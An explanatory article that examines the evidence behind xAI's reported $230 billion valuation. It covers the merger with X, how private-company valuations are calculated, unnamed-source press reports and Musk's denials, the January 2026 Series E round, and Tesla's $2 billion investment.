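# xAI's $230 billion valuation and its fundraising in 2025 and 2026

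## What xAI was, and what a startup's valuation measures

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded in March 2023. It makes Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot built on them. On January 6, 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, and the broadcaster CNBC put its valuation at about $230 billion. xAI itself gave no valuation. Nor did it disclose how much of the $20 billion it would have to pay back, or how it had counted the 600 million users it mentioned.

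Outsiders can now check most of this. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, and had to publish xAI's figures along with its own when it prepared to sell shares to the public that June. The figures are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), or "the SpaceX filing" for short. A company must file a registration statement with the US securities regulator before it offers shares to the public.

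### The company and its merger with X

xAI earns money from Grok by selling subscriptions to individuals, businesses and government bodies, and by charging software developers for access to the models. It trains the models in data centers of its own. The flagship, Colossus, stands in Memphis, Tennessee, and a second group, Colossus II, straddles Memphis and the nearby town of Southaven, Mississippi.

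On March 28, 2025, xAI took over X, the social network Musk had bought as Twitter in 2022. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt), Bensinger reported for Reuters in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*. The two values total $113 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) put the combined company at more than $100 billion, not including the debt.

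The $113 billion figure is weaker evidence of value than it looks, because no outside investor paid cash at that price. Musk controlled both companies, and one xAI investor told Reuters that Musk had not asked investors for approval. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought the $45 billion price for X was no coincidence, since it was $1 billion more than Musk paid in 2022.

The deal was also a share swap, so the owners' stakes depended only on the ratio between the two companies' values. The SpaceX filing gives that ratio as 2.776 shares of the merged company for each X share and one for each old xAI share. Had Musk valued xAI at $40 billion and X at $16.5 billion, the ratio would have been the same, and so would every shareholder's stake. The accounts don't help in checking the price either. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX's accounts carry the assets of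 X and xAI at their old book values and record no new goodwill, which is normally the amount a buyer pays above the fair value of a company's net assets.

SpaceX bought the merged company less than a year after the merger, again mainly with shares. xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, after President Trump pushed for the term "super intelligence", Musk said he would change the name to SpaceXSI (Reuters, 2026, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*). The company was still called xAI throughout its fundraising in 2025 and January 2026.

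### Where the valuation of a private company comes from

A publicly traded company's market value is its current share price multiplied by its number of shares. A private company has no market share price and usually publishes no accounts. X and xAI were both private when they merged, so they did not have to disclose their finances (Ortutay, 2025, *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*). Analysts usually value a private company by waiting for it to sell new shares, then multiplying the price per share in that sale by the company's total number of shares (*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, 2024).

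Such a sale is a funding round, in which the company raises money from a group of investors on the same or similar terms within a set period. Rounds after the earliest stage are labeled with letters, so Series A comes before Series B. In January 2026, xAI announced that it had completed its Series E. The money may come as equity or as debt. Equity is money that investors give in return for part ownership, and the company does not have to pay it back. Debt is money that it must repay by an agreed date, normally with interest. A company can announce the total of the two as money "raised", but only the equity part has a share price, from which readers can work out what investors thought the company was worth.

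The standard way to count a company's shares is the fully diluted share count, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *Term Sheet Basics* explains for founders. It includes the ordinary shares that people already hold (common stock) and the shares the company has set aside for future staff awards. It also includes the shares that would be created if holders converted all convertible securities and used all options and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price.

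Take an invented company with 100 shares, fully diluted. It sells 10 new ones to an investor at $2 each.

| | Shares | Price per share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale (pre-money) | 100 | $2 | $200 |
| New shares | 10 | $2 | $20 |
| After the sale (post-money) | 110 | $2 | $220 |

The pre-money valuation is $200 and the post-money valuation is $220. The company has received $20 from one investor, who bought one-eleventh of it. The $220 figure comes from multiplying that $20 by eleven, and nobody has offered to pay that much for the whole company.

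The result depends on which shares are counted. If 15 of the original 100 shares exist only as unused staff options, an analyst who leaves them out counts 95 shares after the sale and gets $190 for the same round at the same price. Published figures mix such methods. *What Makes a Peer?* (2026), a study that trains a model to predict private valuations, takes its post-money figures from press releases, from issued shares reported in regulatory filings, and from authorized shares with a discount applied. Authorized shares are the most that a company's own rules allow it to issue, and it may never sell them all.

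### Why the basis matters

Suppose a newspaper writes that the invented company "raised $20 at a valuation of $220" without saying whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. If the $220 is post-money, the shares cost $2 each, as above. If it is pre-money, the 100 old shares are worth $220 in total, the price is $2.20 a share, and the company is worth $240 after the sale. The two post-sale values differ by $20, the size of the round.

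The share of the company an investor gets depends on whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. In an example from the staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), an investor who puts in $250,000 at a $1 million valuation owns 20 percent of the company if the valuation is pre-money and 25 percent if it is post-money.

The difference is larger for xAI. If the whole $20 billion was equity, "a valuation of $230 billion" could mean that the company was worth $210 billion before the money came in and $230 billion after, or $230 billion before and $250 billion after. If some of the $20 billion was debt, the gap narrows, because borrowed money creates no new shares. xAI left out both the valuation and the split between equity and debt. Without the split, even a reader who has the valuation cannot convert it from one basis to the other.

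OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a real example. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, traces OpenAI's headline valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 to a pre-money figure of $730 billion plus a $122 billion round. Both valuations are correct, but the post-money figure is a sixth higher. A difference like that becomes an error when someone compares one company's pre-money figure with another's post-money figure.

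### What the multiplication leaves out

Investors in a funding round usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the common stock held by founders and employees does not. The most important is usually the liquidation preference, the amount that preferred shareholders receive before common shareholders get anything if the company is sold or wound up. Preferred stock may also carry priority for dividends and protection if the company later sells shares at a lower price.

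Suppose the invented company's 10 new shares are preferred, each with a preference equal to the $2 the investor paid, and the other 100 are common. If a buyer later takes over the company for $120, the investor collects $20 first and the common shareholders divide the remaining $100, so they get $1 a share while the investor gets $2. If the buyer pays $330 instead, the investor converts to common stock because that pays more, and everyone gets $3 a share. The preference makes a difference only when the company sells for less than its post-money valuation of $220. The investor's $2 therefore bought both a share and insurance against a fall in the company's value. A common share lacks that insurance and is worth somewhat less than $2, so multiplying $2 by all 110 shares overstates what they are worth together.

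Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated the overstatement for 135 US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read the terms of each class of shares in legal filings and valued each class separately. Reported post-money valuations averaged 48 percent above the estimated fair value, and were more than 100 percent above it for 14 of the companies.

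That average does not apply to xAI. Gornall and Strebulaev attribute the gap to the major protections that most of the companies they studied had given recent investors, and the overstatement is larger when the terms are more generous. The terms that the SpaceX filing describes for xAI are fairly plain. Holders of each series of preferred stock, including Series E, were to receive the greater of the original price plus any declared but unpaid dividends, or what they would get by converting to common stock. This is the same arrangement as in the example above, and it makes a headline valuation somewhat too high, by an amount that depends on how likely investors thought a sale at a low price was.

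A company's debt and cash make the price of its shares differ from the value of its business. By Musk's own figures, X's business was worth $45 billion and its shares $33 billion, because it owed lenders $12 billion. Cash has the opposite effect, since the $220 post-money valuation of the invented company includes the $20 that the investor has just paid in. Peterson adds a complication particular to AI companies, some of whose investors also sell them computing services and may gain from those sales as well as from their shares. Such an investor can afford to pay more for a share than it would be worth to someone with nothing to sell.

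### What the evidence has to settle

We need to find out how much xAI raised in the January 2026 round, how much of that was equity and how much was debt, what price investors paid per share and on what share count, how many people used its products, and how the price compared with those of its rivals. The evidence is much better on some of these points than on others.

The SpaceX filing ranks highest. An independent auditor examined its annual accounts, and US law forbids deceit in the sale of securities, so SpaceX had strong reasons to get the numbers right. The filing is close to decisive on the equity and the share price, since it lists every series of xAI's preferred stock with its price and number of shares outstanding. It is less useful on xAI's business, because SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its "AI segment", without separate accounts for either. The user figures are weaker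 still. SpaceX defines monthly active users as registered users who have interacted with Grok or X at least once in 30 days, tries to avoid counting the same person twice, and tells readers to treat the result as an estimate.

SpaceX later bought xAI and then listed its own shares. Shares changed hands at stated prices in both transactions. But Musk controlled both companies in the acquisition, as he had in xAI's merger with X, and in the listing the public bought shares in a company with rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI.

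Announcements by xAI and its investors are good first-hand evidence for what they include, such as the total raised and the names of the backers, but a private company decides what goes into a press release. When a company sells shares privately under the exemptions known as Regulation D, the regulator asks only for a short notice, Form D, with basics such as the size of the offering and the date of the first sale.

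Press reports based on unnamed sources rank lower as evidence, though they are often the first to give a price for a round and may be the only ones for months. Readers cannot tell whether the source was a buyer, a seller or someone who knew of the deal without being a party to it, or whether the terms under discussion were ever signed. Such a report is fair evidence that someone was discussing a figure on a certain date, but poor evidence that anyone paid it.

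Rivals' valuations are relevant only to the last of the five points. They can show whether investors paid more for xAI than for OpenAI or Anthropic relative to sales or users, provided that the valuations are all pre-money or all post-money and users are counted the same way. The comparison can't establish that any of these companies was worth its price, because the same investors' optimism may have raised all the valuations.

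## What unnamed sources reported in 2025, and what Musk denied

Until xAI announced its Series E in January 2026, the public knew of the round only through news reports that cited unnamed sources. Bloomberg, CNBC and the Wall Street Journal published the main reports, and Musk denied three of them. Readers can check both the reports and his denials against the share records in the SpaceX filing.

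### The reports and the replies

On July 11, 2025, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* (2025) cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that xAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of as much as $200 billion. xAI had recently raised $10 billion, half equity and half debt, and the source said it now wanted another $10 billion. Musk replied on X the same day: "xAI is not seeking funding right now. We have plenty of capital."

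On September 19 David Faber of CNBC reported that xAI was raising $10 billion, mainly for data centers and staff, at a valuation of $200 billion. Reuters' account of the story, published in The Financial Express as *Musk says xAI is not raising capital after CNBC report* (2025), described the valuation as post-money. CNBC's sources had direct knowledge of the matter, according to Wealth Professional's *Musk denies xAI's $10 billion fundraising claim*. Within hours Musk wrote, "Fake news. xAI is not raising any capital right now."

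Bloomberg reported the same valuation that day in *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025), but said xAI had already raised the money, in a round of over $10 billion. One unnamed person said the investors included Valor Capital, the Qatar Investment Authority, and Prince Al Waleed bin Talal through his company Kingdom Holding. Another said xAI wanted $3.5 billion of debt for data centers as part of the round.

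Less than three weeks later, the round was again described as "ongoing", at twice the size. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) reported this on October 8, and Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia to invest in Musk’s xAI as part of US$20bil funding* (2025) carries a longer version. The $20 billion would consist of about $7.5 billion of equity, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion of debt. The deal used a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for a single transaction, which would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for five years. The lenders would have a claim on the chips, not on xAI.

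CNBC returned to the story on November 13, first reporting that xAI "has raised" $15 billion, which added $5 billion to the $10 billion round reported in September. OODA Loop's news digest *Musk’s xAI raises $15 billion in latest funding round* preserves that wording. Later that day the headline had changed to "is raising", which Torre News' *Musk's xAI is raising $15 billion in latest funding round* (2025) reproduces. Kachwala's *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* reports that Musk answered with the single word "false". Reuters also asked xAI for comment and received what looked like an automated reply: "Legacy Media Lies".

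Five days later the Wall Street Journal reported that xAI was in advanced talks to raise $15 billion of new equity at a valuation of $230 billion. Unlike the earlier story, this one named someone involved, saying that Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, had presented the terms to investors that evening. The Journal did not know whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money, according to the Reuters summary in LexisNexis' *Musk’s xAI in advanced talks to raise $15 billion*. Reuters asked xAI about this story too, and xAI gave the same three-word reply.

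On November 25 Faber reported that his sources expected xAI to close a $15 billion round on December 19, and he specified that the $230 billion valuation was pre-money, according to Newsio's *Musk’s xAI to close $15 billion funding round in December*. Investors had until the end of November 25 to settle their allocations, or how much of the round each would get. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk-backed xAI’s $15 billion Series E deadline reportedly extended* instead describes December 19 as a new, later deadline for allocations, which looks like a confusion of the allocation deadline with the closing date.

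| Date (2025) | Outlet and sources | Amount | Valuation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 11 | Bloomberg, one person | $10 billion | Up to $200 billion | Musk: "We have plenty of capital" |
| September 19 | CNBC, people with direct knowledge | $10 billion | $200 billion, post-money | Musk: "Fake news" |
| September 19 | Bloomberg, one person on the round, another on the debt | Over $10 billion | $200 billion | None reported |
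| October 8 | Bloomberg, several people | $20 billion, up to $12.5 billion of it debt | None given | None reported |
| November 13 | CNBC, several people | $15 billion | $200 billion | Musk: "False"; xAI: "Legacy Media Lies" |
| November 18 | Wall Street Journal, people who knew of Birchall's presentation | $15 billion, all equity | $230 billion, basis unclear | xAI: "Legacy Media Lies" |
| November 25 | CNBC, several people | $15 billion | $230 billion, pre-money | None reported |

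### What "False" could have meant

Musk did not explain his November 13 answer. He may have meant that xAI was not raising money, that CNBC had the amount or valuation wrong, or that the deal was unfinished.

The share records are hard to reconcile with a flat denial that xAI was raising money. According to the SpaceX filing, investors held about $13.5 billion of Series E stock on December 31, seven weeks after the denial. xAI could in theory have started the round after November 13, but Birchall was presenting terms to investors on November 18, and the Journal's sources described the talks as advanced, which would be unusual for a round less than a week old.

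CNBC's $15 billion was also right, at least as a target. OODA Loop's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* summarizes the January announcement, in which xAI said it had exceeded a "$15 billion targeted round size". Musk could still have objected to the valuation. Reuters took CNBC's story to mean that xAI was raising the whole $15 billion at a $200 billion valuation, and every valuation reported after that day was $230 billion. But CNBC used the $200 billion to describe the September round and didn't clearly apply it to the new money. If the valuation was Musk's complaint, he may have been correcting a number that CNBC hadn't applied to the new round.

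Musk's answer is best read as an objection to the tense. A company has not raised money until investors have committed to buy and paid, and twelve days after writing "has raised", CNBC itself reported that the round would close in December. The first version of the story was therefore probably false in this narrow sense, though the later headline was not. What Musk was denying also depends on which version he saw. McNamee's *xAI in advanced talks to raise USD15 billion* reports that Musk wrote "false" on a post about CNBC's article, so he may have been objecting only to the wording of that post.

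Musk's reply can therefore be defended as literally true, on the valuation or on the timing, but it was still misleading. Most people who read "false" under a story about a fundraising would wrongly conclude that there was no fundraising.

A Form D notice, which is due within 15 days of the first sale under Regulation D, would narrow this down by giving the date of the first Series E sale. xAI filed its *Form D* (2024) on December 5, 2024, the month it closed a $6 billion round. No such notice for Series E has come to light. A company can also rely on a more general exemption for private sales that doesn't require the form, so the lack of a notice isn't evidence that the sale came late. A Series E notice might also be under another name, because the 2024 notice was for X.AI Corp., the company before its merger with X. Based on the available dates, the first sale could have come before or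 after Musk's denial.

His earlier denials are harder to test because both contain the words "right now". In July, Bloomberg's source said only that xAI was in talks, and the filing records only share sales, so it can't show whether those talks took place. His remark about having plenty of capital was at least plausible, since xAI had just raised $10 billion. Bloomberg reported in October that the company was spending $1 billion a month, a figure Musk disputed. At that rate, the $10 billion would have lasted less than a year.

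The September denial was much broader, since "any capital" covers debt as well as equity, but Bloomberg's October report described a financing that was already under way. Quartz's *Musk's xAI raises $20 billion* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two. If a separate vehicle borrowed the money and bought the chips, Musk could argue that xAI itself was raising nothing. Quartz also suggests a motive for the denial, since a company that admits it needs money may have to pay more to raise it. This is a journalist's guess, which Musk has not confirmed, but the motive would apply to almost any founder in the middle of negotiations and is a good reason to give such denials little weight.

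The reply "Legacy Media Lies" deserves even less weight. Reuters received it when asking about CNBC's story of November 13 and again when asking about the Journal's, although the two stories gave different valuations. The reply is therefore not evidence for or against either figure.

Musk had denied reports of a $200 billion valuation three times, but he was silent on the reports of $230 billion. Press accounts of the Journal's story quote only his "false" from the week before. He may have been silent because the figure was correct, but he had a reason not to deny it either way. Birchall had already given the terms to a group of investors, and a public denial would have contradicted Musk's own representative while Musk was trying to raise money from them.

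### The missing $200 billion round

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, states as fact that xAI raised $10 billion in equity at a $200 billion valuation in September 2025. xAI's preferred stock shows no sign of such a sale.

According to the SpaceX filing, xAI sold Series D at $36.56 a share and Series E at $75.46. Gracia Group's *xAI* (2025), a broker's listing of xAI shares for sale, pairs the $36.56 price with the $113 billion valuation from the merger with X. With the same number of shares, a $200 billion valuation would mean about $65 a share, or a few dollars less if the $200 billion already included the new money. The filing shows no series priced between Series D and Series E. The terms of SpaceX's purchase of xAI set out how each series converted into SpaceX shares and list no others, so xAI did not create one in the weeks before the deal either.

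The broker's listing is a small piece of evidence. Gracia Group updated it on October 30, six weeks after the September reports, and it still gave $36.56 as the price in xAI's last round. The seller was offering 125,000 common shares at a gross price of $39 each, about 40 percent below what a $200 billion valuation implies. Common stock is worth somewhat less than preferred, but the gap is not usually that large when investors are eager to buy into a company. However, the low price also casts doubt on the listing, because anyone who had read the September headlines had good reason to ask for more. The entry may have been out of date despite the October update.

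CNBC and Bloomberg counted the September money differently. In November, CNBC treated it as the first $10 billion of a $15 billion Series E. In October, Bloomberg counted it toward the chip-buying vehicle, describing the $20 billion as the same fundraising effort it had "previously reported" at half the amount. Bloomberg also put the corporate equity and debt xAI had already raised that year at about $10 billion, the same sum it had reported in July. If Bloomberg had still counted the September sale as corporate fundraising, the total should have been about $20 billion.

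The investors' names don't establish which of these accounts is correct. Valor and the Qatar Investment Authority were on Bloomberg's list in September and also appear in xAI's Series E announcement, which supports CNBC (assuming Bloomberg's "Valor Capital" and xAI's "Valor Equity Partners" are the same backer). But Valor was also leading the equity part of the vehicle. OODA Loop doesn't name Kingdom Holding among the Series E investors, but its list also mentions "other key partners".

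The amounts slightly support Bloomberg's account. If the $3.5 billion of debt in its September story was part of the $10 billion, about $6.5 billion of equity remains, which is not far from the $7.5 billion planned for the vehicle. But both September reports gave a valuation for xAI, which investors in a company that owns chips would not need to agree on. At least some of the September talks must therefore have been about xAI's own shares.

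If CNBC was right that September's investors ended up in Series E, the accounts suggest they paid the higher Series E price rather than the one they had discussed, which valued xAI at $200 billion. Companies normally record preferred stock at what investors paid, less the cost of the sale. If investors had put in $10 billion at the lower price, their Series E shares would have carried liquidation preferences of at least $11.5 billion, and the book value of the series should be at least $1.5 billion below its total preference. The actual gap is $13 million, on a total preference of $13,523 million. Accounting rules might hide a discount if investors had first bought another security and then swapped it for Series E, but the simplest reading is that everyone who held Series E by the end of 2025 had paid about $75.46 a share.

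Most likely, investors discussed a $200 billion valuation in September, some agreed in principle, and the price rose before xAI issued any shares. That would make the September round an early stage of Series E. The year-end figures don't prove this, and they don't rule out Bloomberg's version, in which much of the money went into the vehicle. They also cover only preferred stock, so they would not show a sale of common shares or of notes that xAI later repaid. The best source for further evidence is SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter of 2026, which includes a statement of preferred stock for the nine months to September 30, 2025. Any sale of xAI preferred shares before October should appear there, though a reader would have to separate it from Series D, which xAI also sold in 2025.

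### How much the sources knew

The reports became more accurate as the deal came closer. In July a single source gave a valuation of "as much as" $200 billion. That was at best a price someone hoped to get, so a headline with the words "at a $200 billion valuation" would wrongly suggest that the price was settled. By late November the sources had the target right, and the valuation they gave was the one CNBC still used in January.

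Quartz relayed a report that SpaceX had put $2 billion into xAI's mid-2025 round, which was reported as $5 billion of equity and $5 billion of debt. The filing shows that xAI issued 175.0 million Series D shares, of which outside holders owned 120.1 million and SpaceX owned 54.9 million. At $36.56 each, SpaceX's shares cost $2.0 billion, which matches the report. All 175.0 million shares come to $6.4 billion at that price, so either the reported $5 billion of equity was too low or xAI sold more Series D shares after the story came out.

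Reported valuations were less reliable than reported amounts. In September, Wealth Professional reported that the mid-2025 round was believed to have valued xAI at $150 billion, and that the data firm PitchBook had put the company at $75 billion in July. If the broker's listing correctly pairs the Series D price with a $113 billion valuation, that price matches neither figure. A source can confirm an amount from a bank transfer or a commitment letter, but a valuation also depends on the share count and the basis, and two people discussing it may assume different ones.

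Agreement between outlets is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bloomberg and CNBC both reported $200 billion on September 19, but both could have got the number from the same summary of proposed terms if an investor had received one and shown it around. On November 25 CNBC said that its new story confirmed its earlier one, but the new story confirmed only the $15 billion and gave a different valuation and a closing date still to come. Faber had written both stories, possibly with the same sources. The Journal's report is the best evidence in the series because it described an event with a named speaker, an audience and a date. Several people heard Birchall's terms, and any of them could have contradicted a false account.

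The $20 billion in Bloomberg's October story was mostly debt, meant for a vehicle that would own chips. In January, xAI announced a $20 billion Series E and did not mention a split between debt and equity. Nothing published in between connects the two, and the matching totals are not enough to conclude that the October story was an early report of the January round.

None of the reports gave a price per share or a number of shares, so nobody outside the deal could check the valuations. The Journal knew who had presented the terms and on which evening, but could not say whether the $230 billion included the new money.

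## What xAI and its investors announced in January 2026

xAI confirmed the round on January 6, 2026, after months of reports and denials. It said on its website that it had completed its Series E and raised $20 billion, exceeding its $15 billion target. It named eight investors but gave no valuation. Tesla joined the round later and had to report its purchase to its shareholders, so its disclosures are a second source on the price.

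### What xAI said and what it left out

Six of the eight named investors are investment firms or state funds: Valor Equity Partners, Stepstone Group, Fidelity Management & Research, the Qatar Investment Authority, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Baron Capital Group. The other two are the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment arm of the network equipment maker Cisco. xAI listed these two separately as "strategic investors" that were helping it expand its data centers. It also mentioned "other key partners" without naming them.

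xAI said it would spend the money on data centers, AI products and research, but gave no amounts or dates. It was more specific about what it already had. It said it ended 2025 with computing power equal to more than a million H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI), and it claimed about 600 million monthly active users across X and Grok.

The statement did not give the valuation, the split between equity and debt, or the amount each investor put in. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) noted the same day that the split and the individual amounts were missing, and Asianet Newsable noted that the valuation was missing.

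xAI had been more open before. When it raised $6 billion in its Series B in May 2024, Musk posted the valuation on X and specified that it was the value before the investment, Fortune (2024) reported. xAI has not explained why it said less in 2026.

Without the individual amounts, the list of investors is weaker evidence for the valuation than it looks. If a fund studied xAI's accounts and then invested $3 billion, that would be good evidence for the price, but the list would look the same if the fund had put in $20 million to keep up with the others, which would not be good evidence.

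Two accounts disagree about how much of the $20 billion was equity and how much was debt. On January 7, Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that had advised xAI, posted a notice titled *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026). The firm was in a position to know, but the notice advertises its services, and only the heading calls the money equity. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Raises $20 Bn in Series E Round* describes the round as including a $12.5 billion debt vehicle for buying chips, as Bloomberg had reported in October. That would leave $7.5 billion of equity, which can't be right for Series E, because investors already held about $13.5 billion of Series E stock on December 31. Share records would show how much more xAI sold after that date.

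The announcement came during an outcry over sexualized images that people had made with Grok. xAI did not mention the outcry in its statement and listed its image generator, Grok Imagine, among its achievements of 2025. We can infer little about the valuation from the controversy, since Birchall had shown investors the $230 billion figure in November.

### How $230 billion became the accepted figure

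CNBC supplied the missing valuation in a January story that said the round would value xAI at about $230 billion, according to Osipov in *Musks AI startup xAI raised $20 billion from Nvidia and Cisco*. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday, called the number a projection. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026) attributed the figure to CNBC's reporting in November.

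In November 2025, CNBC reported that xAI planned to raise $15 billion at a pre-money valuation of $230 billion. The round closed at $20 billion, so The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round* judged that the valuation had probably risen above $230 billion.

If the extra $5 billion bought shares at the price already agreed, it raised only xAI's post-money valuation, from $245 billion to $250 billion. The pre-money valuation would have risen only if xAI had raised the price per share, and no report suggests that it did.

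Sacra later listed the Series E as having closed "at a $230 billion valuation", without giving a basis for the number or saying that it began as a forecast. The venture firm DFJ Growth also posted the news on its website, but it took the amount and the target from xAI's statement and gave no valuation. The $230 billion figure may still be correct, but the evidence for it is the reporting from November, and repeating it in January added no new evidence.

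### When a supplier is also an investor

A financial investor buys shares to make money on them. A strategic investor also expects the deal to help its main business, for example by tying it more closely to a customer. Nvidia and Cisco both sell to xAI, so they could gain from the round even if their xAI shares did badly.

One objection to this kind of investment is that the supplier is helping to create its own sales. Suppose a chipmaker pays a customer $2 billion for shares, and the customer spends the $2 billion on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets its cash back and reports $2 billion of revenue, but it has in effect exchanged chips for shares, and no money has come in from outside.

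The share price can also overstate what the chipmaker paid. If the chips cost $1 billion to make, and the customer would not have bought them without the investment, the chipmaker has in effect paid $1 billion for shares priced at $2 billion. A valuation based on that price is then twice as high as the chipmaker's real outlay implies.

Suppliers have ordinary reasons to back a large buyer. A customer that runs short of money stops ordering, and a chipmaker that depends on a few big customers wants them to survive. It may also think the shares are a good investment. If the customer would have bought the same chips anyway, the supplier has paid full price for its shares, without the discount in the example. So the objection depends on whether the investment led to additional purchases.

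It is unclear how much Nvidia's investment in xAI increased its chip sales, because nobody has published how many of xAI's orders depended on the money. xAI said it had already built up the equivalent of a million H100s before the round closed, so it was already a large Nvidia customer. Bloomberg had reported that Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion, a tenth of the $20 billion round. But if that investment led to $20 billion of additional chip orders, a 10 percent profit on them would recover the whole $2 billion, even if Nvidia's xAI shares became worthless.

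Nvidia's other investments make its support less informative about xAI. In September 2025, it committed up to $100 billion to data centers for OpenAI, one of xAI's main rivals, according to TelecomLive's *Elon Musk’s ChatGPT rival xAI raises $20 billion in funding*. Nvidia gains when either company spends more on chips, so it could invest in xAI without believing that xAI will win or that $230 billion was a fair price.

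The other buyers are better evidence that suppliers did not inflate the price. Fidelity and Baron manage other people's savings and don't sell chips, yet they apparently paid the same $75.46 a share as Nvidia. This argument would be stronger if we knew they had bought a large part of the round.

xAI's "strategic" label also does not cover every investor with a second interest. Valor, the first investor listed, also leases equipment to xAI. The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) reported that SpaceX had disclosed more than $20 billion of lease obligations under agreements between xAI's subsidiaries and Valor, and that Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Because Valor collects rent for years, it benefits when xAI has plenty of cash to pay it. This gave Valor a reason to help the round succeed that Fidelity and Baron did not share, so its purchase is weaker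 evidence than theirs that the price was right.

### Tesla's $2 billion

Tesla was not on xAI's list of investors, but outsiders can follow its purchase more closely than any other investor's. As a public company, it must disclose large deals with businesses that its chief executive controls.

At Tesla's annual meeting on November 6, 2025, shareholders voted on a proposal asking the board to authorize an investment in xAI. The proposal left the investment's "amount and form" to the board, according to PRI, an investor network that tracks such votes, so shareholders were not asked to approve a particular price. The board made no recommendation because Musk runs both companies, Sherwood News reported. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, had told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had not looked into xAI's finances or done the checks an investment would require. Glass Lewis (2025),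 a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the proposal, arguing that shareholders should not decide such a matter.

Shareholders cast about 1.06 billion votes for the proposal and 916 million against, with more than 473 million abstentions, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025). Excluding abstentions, 54 percent were in favor. But Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which lowered support to 43 percent, so the proposal failed. The vote was advisory, so the board could still invest.

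On January 16, 2026, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's Series E stock, and it told shareholders on January 28 in its quarterly update. Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, counted the deal among several surprises for shareholders that day. Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026) noted that some shareholders were already suing Musk, arguing that he had breached his duty to Tesla by founding xAI.

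Tesla had only signed an agreement to invest when Electrek wrote that it "has invested" the money, and it still needed regulatory approval. Before buying a stake worth more than $133.9 million, an investor generally has to notify the US antitrust authorities and wait. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, during the wait, and the merger turned Tesla's right to buy Series E stock into a right to buy ordinary SpaceX shares. The authorities ended the waiting period early, according to Munene's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance*, and Tesla completed the purchase on March 12.

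Tesla therefore never owned any xAI stock, and a count of xAI's Series E shares excludes Tesla's $2 billion. It is also unclear whether xAI's $20 billion included that investment. xAI called the round complete ten days before Tesla signed, which suggests the investment was additional. But Tesla described its purchase as part of the round, and xAI may have counted a commitment it expected.

The antitrust notices may also mislead readers about who got the money. Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that they showed Tesla acquiring its stake from Musk. They probably name Musk because such notices list whoever ultimately controls the company whose shares are changing hands. Tesla's amended annual report describes an agreement with xAI's parent company, not a purchase of Musk's own shares.

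Tesla gave the size of its investment in dollars, and the number of shares follows from the Series E price and the merger terms:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| xAI shares that $2 billion would have bought | $2 billion ÷ $75.46 | 26.5 million |
| SpaceX shares after the merger | 26.5 million × 0.1433 | 3.8 million |
| The same stake after SpaceX's share split | 3.8 million × 5 | 19 million |

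Reuters, as cited by Sacra, reported the ratio of 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. SpaceX split each of its shares into five on May 4, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), so Tesla's stake was 3.8 million shares before the split and 19 million after it.

### Whether Tesla's purchase confirms the price

Tesla told its shareholders it was investing "on market terms consistent with those previously agreed to by other investors". This statement is useful evidence that a common price existed, because a public company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading its shareholders. But the statement also means that Tesla accepted a price other investors had negotiated.

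Tesla's rules for deals with related parties encourage this approach. Its audit committee, a group of directors, must review such deals and considers whether the terms are at least as good as an unrelated party would get. Matching the price that Fidelity and Baron paid would be an easy way to meet that standard, though Tesla could still overpay along with the other investors. The directors may also have made their own estimate of xAI's value. Denholm's remark that they had not examined its finances came before the November vote, so it does not cover the ten weeks after the vote.

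The timing also suggests that Tesla accepted the price without negotiating. It signed after the outcry over Grok's images had raised the risk of fines and new restrictions. A buyer negotiating its own terms might have asked for a discount, but Tesla agreed to the same terms as investors who had committed earlier.

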